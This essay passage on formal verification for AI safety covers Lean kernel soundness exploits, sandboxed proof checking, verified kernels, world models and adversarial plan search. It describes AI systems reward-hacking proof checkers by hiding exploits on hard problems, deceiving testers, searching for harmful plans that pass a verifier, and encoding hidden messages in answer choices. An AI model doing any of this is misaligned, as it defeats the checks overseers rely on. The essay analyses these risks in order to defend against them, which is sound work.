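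Some users suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could bypass the elaborator. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He thinks the kernel must reject bad definitions without relying on the elaborator to catch them.

An AI system that writes its own safety proof is an untrusted source, and it can behave like a hostile author without any hostile intent. Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes how AI systems learn to write Lean by trial and error. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI hope to use the results to verify the world's software. If training rewards every proof that the checker accepts, it rewards an exploit as much as a real proof. An exploit that proves False also earns more reward overall, because any statement follows from False and the system can therefore reuse the exploit on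 every problem in the training set.

This kind of training is the search loop that Kang and Kim describe, with the checker's output as the measure of success, so it may find any soundness bug in the checker. A sudden jump to a perfect score would alert the trainers, but if a system used the exploit only on the hardest problems, they might mistake its results for real ability.

### Separating the proof from its author's code

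The Lean Language Reference recommends checking possibly malicious proofs with a sandbox procedure that relies on a tool called comparator. Comparator exports the submitted proof to a data file, which contains definitions and proofs but no code that the checker would run. A kernel outside the sandbox then reads the file. A hostile program in the submission has no direct way to reach that kernel's memory, which is why the bug of 22 July did not affect comparator's users.

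The export does not help if the kernel wrongly accepts the exported data. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the Collatz disproof still passed after export, and one of the bugs fixed on 10 August could be exploited the same way. The sandbox also has to stay secure while Lean builds the proof, and AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment that same July.

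For very large proofs, even running the check can be difficult. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long. The blogger put the code in a sandbox, in case it deleted files, and soon ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This works if the company is honest, but someone checking a hostile author's proof would not want to rely on a machine that the author provided.

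### Does a second kernel help?

Once a proof is in a data file, other kernels can check it too, but Paulson doubts that this achieves much. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares storing complete proofs for a second program to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He wrote this two days after the Collatz bug came to light, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted.

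Over the next few weeks, nanoda caught all the mistakes that Selsam reported around the start of August and both exploits written by OpenAI's agent. But it also accepted the false proof based on a malformed expression, so checking a proof with two kernels did not always catch an error.

How much a second kernel helps depends on what its users fear. If bugs occurred at random, two separately written kernels would rarely fail on the same proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* uses this reasoning to explain why people can trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" the next day.

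An attacker can defeat both kernels with a different bug in each, as long as a single proof can exploit both bugs. If finding a soundness bug in any one kernel takes a week, defeating five kernels takes about five weeks, plus the work of fitting the exploits together. The attacker's work adds up across kernels rather than multiplying as the odds of a coincidence do.

Timing is a bigger obstacle, because all the bugs have to be unfixed at the same time. Kumar's disproof passed only a copy of nanoda that was a week out of date. If each kernel's developers fix bugs within hours or days, an attacker has little time to use a complete set, although a bug that only the attacker knows about can stay unfixed for years.

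The number of checkers is also a poor measure of how independent they are. Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests, covers more than 30, including one in COBOL and one in Fortran, but some are variants of one another. The checker lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because the relevant part of its code was a port of that kernel.

A private checker has an advantage here because the proof's author can't study it in advance. In an interview in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura recalls that members of the Lean community tested OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with checkers they had built, and the proof passed.

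### Putting less in the kernel

Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. The kernels of two other proof assistants, HOL Light and HOL4, contain only a little logic. Their developers built data types and recursive functions out of that logic, so a mistake in the construction can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Paulson compares this construction to breaking rocks. He recommends these two systems to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and concedes that Isabelle, the proof assistant he helped create, has had more soundness bugs than either.

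He also considers stored proofs unnecessary, because in the design he prefers, the programming language ensures that only the kernel can create a theorem. This protects well against careless users. When the author is hostile, de Moura has the better argument, because a stored proof can be checked by a kernel running in a separate process from the author's code. Without a stored proof, the theorem exists only in the running program's memory, and code that can corrupt that memory could forge it.

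Developers can combine the two ideas. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has written a tool that translates Lean's data types into simpler ones and checks the translation. The tool caught both exploits by OpenAI's agent.

### Proving the checker correct

A more ambitious defence is to prove that the kernel itself has no soundness bugs. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. For Lean, the lean4lean project aims to prove that its own kernel follows a formal description of Lean's logic, but in July the proof did not yet cover the data types behind the Collatz bug. De Moura thinks that finishing that part would have exposed the mistake. Until the proof is complete, lean4lean may be less reliable than the official kernel it is meant to check. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* shows seven wrong answers, while its *Checker "official"* shows none for version 4.35.0 of the official kernel.

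That version, released in October, came with a kernel whose proof is finished. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces this kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, there is a structure in set theory in which they all hold. False does not hold in any structure, so con-leche's checking method can never accept a proof of it, assuming that the set theory is consistent. The proof does not slow con-leche down. Con-leche checks the whole of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds, executing about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

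An AI system wrote the proof about con-leche, and the official kernel checked it, a combination that the bugs of July and August made suspect. An undiscovered bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But this is one fixed proof, which anyone can examine for as long as they like and check with every other kernel. Someone who later submits a false proof to con-leche can't change this earlier one.

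The theorem also doesn't cover Lean's compiler or runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Rust has a different compiler and runtime, so a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each language's compiler or runtime to pass both programs. Lean users can now run all the extra kernels with one command. That command also runs a copy of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, instead of continuing with a wrong answer.

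All this works best on proofs of moderate size. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and he accepts that the current way of using external kernels won't scale that far. Unless that changes, the largest proofs, which are the hardest for people to read, will also get the fewest independent checks.

### A valid proof of something else

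A dishonest author may not need a soundness bug. They can submit a valid proof and rely on the reader to misunderstand what it proves.

Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. This mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that weakens a statement is worse, because the proof then succeeds.

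An expert can spot the zero in a two-line statement in seconds, but some statements are much longer. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what its final statement means. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable evidence if the system is honest, since a botched definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it provides no assurance if the system could have chosen the definitions to make the proof easy.

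Readers can also assume that Lean code proves more than it does, even when no one is trying to mislead them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of those 290, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

To address this problem, Comparator requires a trusted person to write the statement separately. The statement for the spending guard is only a few lines long. When a safety claim depends on thousands of lines of definitions, the trusted person also has to write those definitions or read them very carefully.

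### A bet on 48 hours

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256, payable to charity, on whether these defences will hold. The pessimist wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-written Lean proof of an apparently important result and experts take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined and discussed the proof, and comparator must have accepted it. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

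Both of them expect AI systems to cheat. The pessimist, who has a background in cybersecurity, argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train their systems against Lean and that such training reliably produces cheating. The pessimist wonders whether some of the bugs OpenAI reported were found because a system exploited them in training, although Lean's developers say they were found through a deliberate search. The pessimist adds that a system that learned to beat both the kernel and the people monitoring it would probably be good at deceiving people in general.

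The optimist, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean, expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them. But an exploit that gets past the kernel still has to look normal in every other tool an expert might use, and the Collatz disproof did not. Anyone who wrote its malformed definition out as ordinary Lean code got an error immediately, and Lean's interactive display failed to show it. The commands needed for this kind of trick are also unusual enough to find with a text search. The optimist worries most about a small exploit buried in an enormous proof, and admits to having thought less about misleading statements.

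The Collatz case supports the optimist more than the three days between publication and the bug report suggest, because both human reviewers and Claude could tell that the proof was a cheat. The pessimist's strongest argument is probably that a theorem statement can be misleading. Verified kernels do nothing to prevent this, and ruling it out can take a lot of reading, as with Axiom's 5,600 lines.

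The bet covers only proofs that experts choose to examine. They would examine a disproof of a famous conjecture at once, but hardly anyone would spend two days checking the latest safety certificate for a laboratory's spending guard, so a false certificate might only have to fool the kernels.

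## Can the physical and social world be modelled well enough for a guarantee?

Suppose the laboratory also lets its AI agent heat a vessel of water, which must never exceed 50 degrees. Whether a command to heat breaks this rule depends on the heater, the liquid and anyone who opens the lid. A model of the controller's program includes none of these, so the engineer also needs a world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues set demanding conditions for one.

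### What a world model has to contain

The model needs only an upper limit on how fast the water warms, not an exact prediction of its temperature. Say the heater's power is 200 watts and the vessel always holds a litre of water. The heater supplies 12,000 joules a minute, enough to warm the water by just under 3 degrees, and some of that heat escapes. If the controller allows another minute of heating only when the water is at 47 degrees or below, the water never passes 50. The proof is an induction like the spending guard's, and it covers every rate of warming up to 3 degrees a minute.

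Engineers call such a model a *conservative over-approximation*, because it allows everything the real system can do and usually some things the system can't. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to over-approximate those effects where feasible. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, uses this idea to answer the objection that nobody can measure the complete state of the world. Ammann explains that a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 can be true without being exact.

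A world model also has to represent what its designers don't know. Sometimes they can give a probability, for example if records show that the cooling system fails on one day in a thousand. Sometimes they have no basis for one, as with the chance that a technician leaves the lid open. This second kind is called *Knightian uncertainty*. Dalrymple and colleagues handle it with a set of models *M* that covers the possibilities, and they require the result to hold in all of them. For a plan *a* and an acceptable risk ε, the verifier must show that

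$$P_m(\text{harm}\mid a)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } m\in M.$$

They suggest treating people the same way. They note that a model that accurately predicted human behaviour would itself be a generally intelligent system. So the world model instead specifies a set of things a person might do, and the proof must hold for each of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank above those. They expect engineers to combine these approaches, using rigorous models for sensors and weaker ones for social life. Even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells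 that no one can deduce from those laws.

Including more possible behaviours in a model makes the guarantee cover more cases, but it can restrict the system so much that it becomes useless. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, with brakes that slow it by 7 metres per second every second, needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If the model includes pedestrians who step out one metre ahead, the car can't go faster than about 13 kilometres an hour. If the model leaves them out, the car can travel at a normal speed, but the guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to leave out, and an adversary can then choose that behaviour.

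### Monitoring and a safe fallback

Now suppose the agent fills the vessel with a liquid that heats itself by 20 degrees in a minute as it reacts. If the controller reads 47 degrees and allows a minute of heating, the temperature reaches at least 67. The theorem about water is still true, but it doesn't cover a liquid that releases heat.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations don't match the world model, a simpler backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. In the laboratory, the backup could start the cooling whenever the temperature rises by more than 3 degrees in a minute. Switching the system off may be dangerous, for example if it controls a moving car. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, because a short period is easier to reason about. After that, the system must pass verification again or stop.

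Ammann describes a version of this called the *black-box simplex architecture*. An advanced controller runs the system as long as a simple backup controller could rescue it. If a prediction shows that two more steps would put the system beyond rescue, the backup takes over at the next step. The proof therefore only has to cover the next few steps and doesn't have to show that everything the advanced controller does is safe.

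A monitor can only detect a surprise after it has started. If the liquid catches fire at 60 degrees, an alarm at 67 is too late. The engineer therefore needs a limit on how bad the first surprise can be, which is another claim about the world. An adversary would look for a surprise that is too fast for the backup or that the sensors can't detect.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, commented on Ammann's post that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This isn't quite fair, because the guarantee always depended on the world model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. But it is reasonable to object to the word "guaranteed", which suggests to most people that there is no such condition.

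### A lander and a car

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique was one of the two most substantial that Ammann had found when she wrote her post. Like Fetzer, Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols rather than to physical machines, and adds that nobody has ever proved how an engineered system will behave in the physical world.

Dickson's first case is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander would not fail because of software bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing or the effects of a defective transistor in the computer. He adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to programming. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

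However, these figures are for accidents, and the share of accidents that software causes tells us little about how much a proof about the software would protect against an attacker. If an attacker could reach the lander only by radio, faulty software might be the only way in, and the proof could remove most of the danger. It would not help against an attacker who could tamper with the parachute before launch.

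The case also doesn't show whether engineers could have proved more than they chose to. Ammann argues that people can extend such proofs to physical systems by using cautious models, though she concedes that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones she has in mind and take a lot of labour to build.

Dickson's second case is self-driving cars. Companies have invested heavily in them and lives are at stake, yet the cars come with no proof that they won't crash. Engineers verify properties of the car's internal model of the road, which only roughly approximates the real road.

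Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rulebook that ranks the rules a car must follow in a stated range of driving conditions. Monitors check whether those conditions still hold. If they don't, the monitors hand over to a backup system, ideally before anything goes wrong, and the backup maintains a smaller set of core rules. This is narrower than a proof that the car will never crash, since a car could meet the specification and still, for example, be hit from behind by another driver. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore defend their proposal well, but they also accept most of Dickson's conclusion, because the guarantee would cover the car's conduct under stated conditions, not the safety of everyone on the road.

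### Which DNA is dangerous?

DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA to order, are the hardest of Dickson's cases. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines with a proof that they can't make anything dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that would check that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a cautious limit.

Dickson replies that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection. He estimates that the proposal would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and points out that scientists don't know what much of the RNA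 in the human body does.

Supporters reply that they had a narrower property in mind. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro says that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. He denies proposing that a machine should work out which sequences are safe. The narrower goal is realistic because the proof is very similar to the spending guard's. The machine compares a request with the list and refuses if it finds no match, so the proof doesn't involve any biology. The board makes the biological judgements when it approves the list, and it can get them wrong.

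Dalrymple and colleagues also mention machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences restricts scientists much less than a list of permitted ones, because they can still order anything new, but it is also weaker. A sequence 10,000 letters long has 30,000 variants that differ from it in one letter and about 450 million that differ in two. Many variants would be harmless, but a machine that refused only exact matches would accept all of them. So the engineer has to decide how close a match the machine should refuse, and that decision does depend on biology.

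Ammann suggests a more ambitious over-approximation than either list. Scientists would model how each protein encoded by a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a body. If no combination lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is a big improvement on simulating 36 trillion cells, but it covers only one route to harm. A sequence for a toxin, or for a virus that destroys crops, could pass the test. The test also requires a reliable upper limit on what proteins can do to each other. Ammann acknowledges that the full scheme, which would also include a stock of antibodies against every suspect protein, is beyond current capabilities.

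These replies succeed in defending a machine that works from a list, but they don't show how to build the system in Dalrymple and colleagues' example, which would judge any sequence. Dickson was right to treat that example as part of the proposal.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann answers that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular device. She adds that this works only if people can trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

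### Has the problem moved into the model?

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small modern AI model contains billions of numbers, far too many for current tools to verify in any useful way. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that her approach checks each output before it can have any effect, instead of trying to prove anything about the model's internals.

The more important objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is that a proof relative to a world model has only "moved around" the problem, because someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what might go wrong and why.

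Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem. The engineer who writes down "the vessel always holds a litre of water" gives colleagues something to check, and a colleague may well ask what happens if it holds half a litre. (The water could then warm by almost 6 degrees a minute, and the controller's rule would fail.)

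They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an agent needs to know about only one reactive liquid to overheat the vessel, while the engineer needs a limit that holds for every liquid the agent could get. The agent could also adjust its plan as it went, without ever having a model good enough for a proof.

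Hatfield-Dodds's last argument in the talk is that building AI tools that answer questions, instead of agents that act, would not avoid the danger for long, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing it. Omohundro's answer is to extend the rule of proof-carrying code to everything such a system produces, with a gatekeeper that blocks any solution without a valid proof. This would work wherever the gatekeeper controls access to whatever could do the harm, but it wouldn't stop someone from running a different AI system without a gatekeeper. Omohundro therefore also wants people to harden the infrastructure that such a system might attack.

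### One harmful plan in a million

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss adversaries mainly as a reason to distrust tests. Someone could hide a trigger in an AI model that testers have almost no chance of finding, or a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. They also give an example without deception, in which a self-driving car's million safe miles are good evidence only while other drivers behave as before. Those drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.

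A world model can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent proposes plans for experiments, and the verifier approves those that the world model predicts will be safe. Suppose also that one plan in a million passes but is harmful, because the world model contains a mistake. If the laboratory carried out one random plan a day, the first harmful one would take about 2,700 years to come up, on average.

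An agent that wants to do harm doesn't pick at random. It can consider many plans and submit only the one it likes. If it considers *N* random plans, the chance that at least one passes and is harmful is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N\approx 1-e^{-N/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

| Plans considered | Chance of finding a harmful plan that passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
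| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The laboratory sees none of this search. It receives one plan, with a valid certificate.

The calculation assumes that the agent can recognise a harmful plan when it finds one. To do that, the agent must know something that the laboratory's model leaves out, such as how the reactive liquid behaves. If it knew only what was in the model, every plan that passed would look equally safe. In another respect, the calculation understates the risk, because an agent that knows where the model is weak can start its search there.

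An agent can cause harm without intending to. Suppose the laboratory asks for the fastest plan, and the same mistake that makes a harmful plan look safe also makes it look faster than all the others. An agent that picks whichever of a million plans looks fastest will then choose a harmful one 63 per cent of the time. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this law in connection with specifications, and want specifications that can be fully satisfied, so that the AI system has no reason to keep optimising. An agent that took the first plan that looked safe and fast enough would be back to a risk of about one in a million.

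A probability estimated from ordinary use doesn't protect against an adversary that searches for failures, because it averages over the plans people ordinarily make, and the adversary picks the worst plan it can find. The same problem affects a calculation that Dalrymple and colleagues use as an illustration. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, they calculate that a system proved safe for *n* steps will in reality be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an ε of one in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 90 per cent. This is correct if the bound ε holds whatever the system does. But if engineers estimated ε by watching normal operation, a system that sought out unusual situations could make the model wrong at every step.

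A worst-case bound, by contrast, applies to every plan separately. If even the most dangerous plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the agent cannot raise the chance above that by considering more plans. The rule for heating water is a worst-case bound, because no sequence of commands can take a litre of water above 50 degrees.

The risk still accumulates when the laboratory carries out many plans. A million plans, each with an independent one-in-a-million risk, have a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. To keep the total risk to one in a million, the laboratory would need a bound of about one in a trillion for each plan, or a bound on the whole series.

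A worst-case bound also fails if the real world does something that no model in the set *M* allows. The agent then searches for such behaviour instead, as it did with the reactive liquid. The limits in the model must therefore hold even when somebody is trying to break them. For a litre of water and a 200-watt heater, the limit of 3 degrees a minute follows from the conservation of energy, so nobody can break it. "Technicians rarely leave the lid open" may be just as accurate in an ordinary year, but an agent could break it by asking a technician to leave it open.

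### When an AI system helps to write the world model

Writing world models of complicated systems by hand would take far too long, so supporters expect AI systems to do much of the work. An AI system could then introduce a mistake that it, or a copy of it, would later exploit.

A proof checker can catch a false proof, but no program can check a whole world model against the world. A model can also be wrong even when every statement offered in support of it is true. An AI system could accurately report that the contents never warmed by more than 3 degrees a minute in 500 trials, but omit that every trial used water.

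Checking a sample of the model doesn't help much. Suppose the model has 10,000 statements, one of them is dangerously wrong, and an expert examines 100 chosen at random. The expert has a 1 per cent chance of finding the bad one. To have a 95 per cent chance, the expert would have to read 9,500.

Ammann therefore opposes automating the work completely. She wants narrow AI systems that are good at the modelling language to assist human experts, and she wants people to be able to read and audit the models. AI systems would also look for surprising consequences of a draft, such as a prediction that the temperature will be the same whatever liquid is in the vessel. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking whether a machine-made model gives enough weight to published scientific theories. This check could expose a model that ignored well-known chemistry, but not one that was wrong about something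 new.

These checks are most useful if the AI system that looks for mistakes is independent of the one that wrote the model. Two copies of the same system might miss the same things, or cooperate. Measurements don't have this problem. A chemist who heated a few different liquids would soon discover the mistake about the vessel. But the chemist has to think to try other liquids, and no one can run the equivalent experiment on a power grid or a population.

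In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the ARIA programme's thesis, Ammann acknowledges that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust becomes concentrated in specifications and assumptions. ARIA is funding tools to help people audit them. The programme assumes that AI systems can be very useful without anyone trusting them blindly, but Ammann lists as an open question how much of that usefulness depends on the systems being reliable and well aligned.

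### What ARIA is now trying to do

The programme began with larger ambitions for world models. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, wrote that people would eventually be able to build human-auditable models that comprehensively cover the physical phenomena and "social affordances" on which human flourishing depends. The programme set out to show that AI could manage things like energy grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees.

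ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI systems for the work. In an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that by then he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon anyway. The £18 million set aside for that team went towards tools for modelling and proof.

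ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that the original plan relied on the possibility that the riskiest AI systems would not become openly available, and that progress in AI has disproved this. Ammann adds that international agreement to put powerful AI systems behind gatekeepers has become less likely.

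The £59 million programme runs until the end of 2027 and now funds eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Some of the earlier physical work continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and is building mathematical models of it. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later goals in the thesis. For scientific models of subjects such as climate and epidemics, the thesis suggests that the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

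ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so the change doesn't show that modelling the physical world failed. But the programme will now produce less evidence on the question that divides Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the main proposal was less than a year old, which was a fair answer in early 2025 but is a weaker one now.

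### Limits people can state, and manipulation

The best candidates for a guarantee are limits on something that engineers can measure and that an adversary can affect only through channels the engineers control. Examples are the money leaving an account, the temperature of a vessel with known contents, the sequences a DNA machine will make, and the places where a chip will run. Ammann thinks her approach suits subjects that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. A supply chain depends on people, but a planner may only need to know what large numbers of them do on average. Relying on the average is safer when nobody is trying to organise them.

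For other properties, people can say roughly what they want but lack a model that would let them prove it. "This new virus cannot infect a human" has a fairly clear meaning, but it is hard to find a reliable upper limit on what the virus's proteins can do. Better biology might one day provide one.

"The system never manipulates anyone" is harder still, because there is no agreed way to write it as a formula. A rule against false statements wouldn't be enough, since a salesperson can mislead a customer by choosing which true things to mention. A rule against changing people's minds would forbid too much, because good doctors do that too. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the recipient, and people disagree about what counts as harm. One could instead forbid advice the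 system believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

Ammann accepts that her approach is a poor fit for chatbots. But she also wants to contain AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it.

Ammann's proposal avoids the question by limiting what the system can communicate. If an AI system can choose among 1,024 equally good designs for a bridge, its choice can carry a hidden message of 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then either give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, engineers could limit the number of bits instead.

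This is a worst-case bound, and it holds however clever the system is, provided that nothing else about the answer carries information. Another commenter pointed out that the time the system takes to answer could also carry a message. The bound applies only to problems with one or very few provably correct answers, and most requests to AI systems are not like that. It also doesn't limit the effect of the answer itself, which may change what people believe or do even when the system had no choice about what to answer. Over a thousand questions the system could send a thousand bits, and nobody knows how many bits it would take to manipulate someone.

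## Is the defender better off once the attack has moved?

Attackers do move to whatever a proof leaves out, so the weak claim about relocation is true. The strong claim is that the defender gains nothing. If that is also true, verified systems should be about as easy to break as ordinary ones, but in different places. Several groups have produced evidence on this.

### Where testers find bugs in verified software

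Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe one of the first large tests of compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random but legal C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced a wrong program without warning.

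CompCert, the largely verified compiler, also had bugs at first, but they were outside the proof. Some were in the front end, which reads the programmer's text and was then unverified. Two came from a gap in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field that can't hold a number below −32,768, but the model set no limit, so CompCert could try to put −44,432 there. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected such numbers, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

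Csmith also found bugs in the optimising part of all the other compilers, but none in CompCert's, which is verified. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which the researchers could find no wrong translations. So the proof had removed a large class of bugs, and similar numbers had not appeared elsewhere.

The evidence is less favorable for verified distributed systems, which run on several machines and have to stay consistent when some fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Eleven were in the thin layer that connects the verified code to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification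 tools. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocol code. Because the proofs had narrowed down where to look, the researchers then built a toolkit that tests only the boundary between verified and unverified parts. It could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. An attacker could build the same toolkit, so the defender has to use it first.

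### A helicopter with the attackers already inside

HACMS, a project run by the American military research agency DARPA, tested its software against human attackers, whereas compiler tests use random programs. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. They used the verified seL4 kernel to keep the programs on the helicopter's computer separate from one another. Then a *red team*, a group of hired attackers, tried to break in.

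The red team had six weeks, and the engineers started the team off with full control of a Linux system that ran on the helicopter's computer and handled the camera. The attackers could crash that system, but they couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight.

This is strong evidence against the claim that attacks *only* move. The defenders handed over Linux, which is large and full of bugs, and the kernel's proof meant that they could tolerate losing it.

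We can't tell from the exercise how much the proof contributed, because the engineers had also redesigned the software and written parts of it in safer programming languages. A careful redesign without any proof might have stopped many of the same attacks. The attackers' six weeks of failure also don't show that no route existed. A company with thousands of AI agents can now search for one far more extensively than a skilled team could in the 2010s.

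### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, tried formal proof on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines.

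Writing specifications for so many libraries would have taken years, so the project reused existing tests. Many libraries come with a *fuzz harness*, a small program that passes a fuzzer's random bytes to the library and waits for a crash. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how Theorem's tools turned each harness into a theorem. The tools compile the library and harness into one program for a RISC-V processor, with extra checks that make it crash on any illegal memory access. The theorem is that this program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, whatever the modelled operating system does. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

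If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem about the repaired version. Claude could easily cheat by "repairing" a program so that it does nothing and therefore can't crash. The project discouraged this by penalising changes, and people audited a log of them.

The agents proved the theorem for 239 entry points and found hundreds of bugs on the way. RBC-Ukraine lists some of them, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination a fuzzer would rarely try. Another let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. The repaired code no longer has these bugs, even if attackers move elsewhere.

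Attempting a proof can help the defender even if nobody finishes it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an Anthropic engineer who asked a model to formalise one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, yet they warn that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct.

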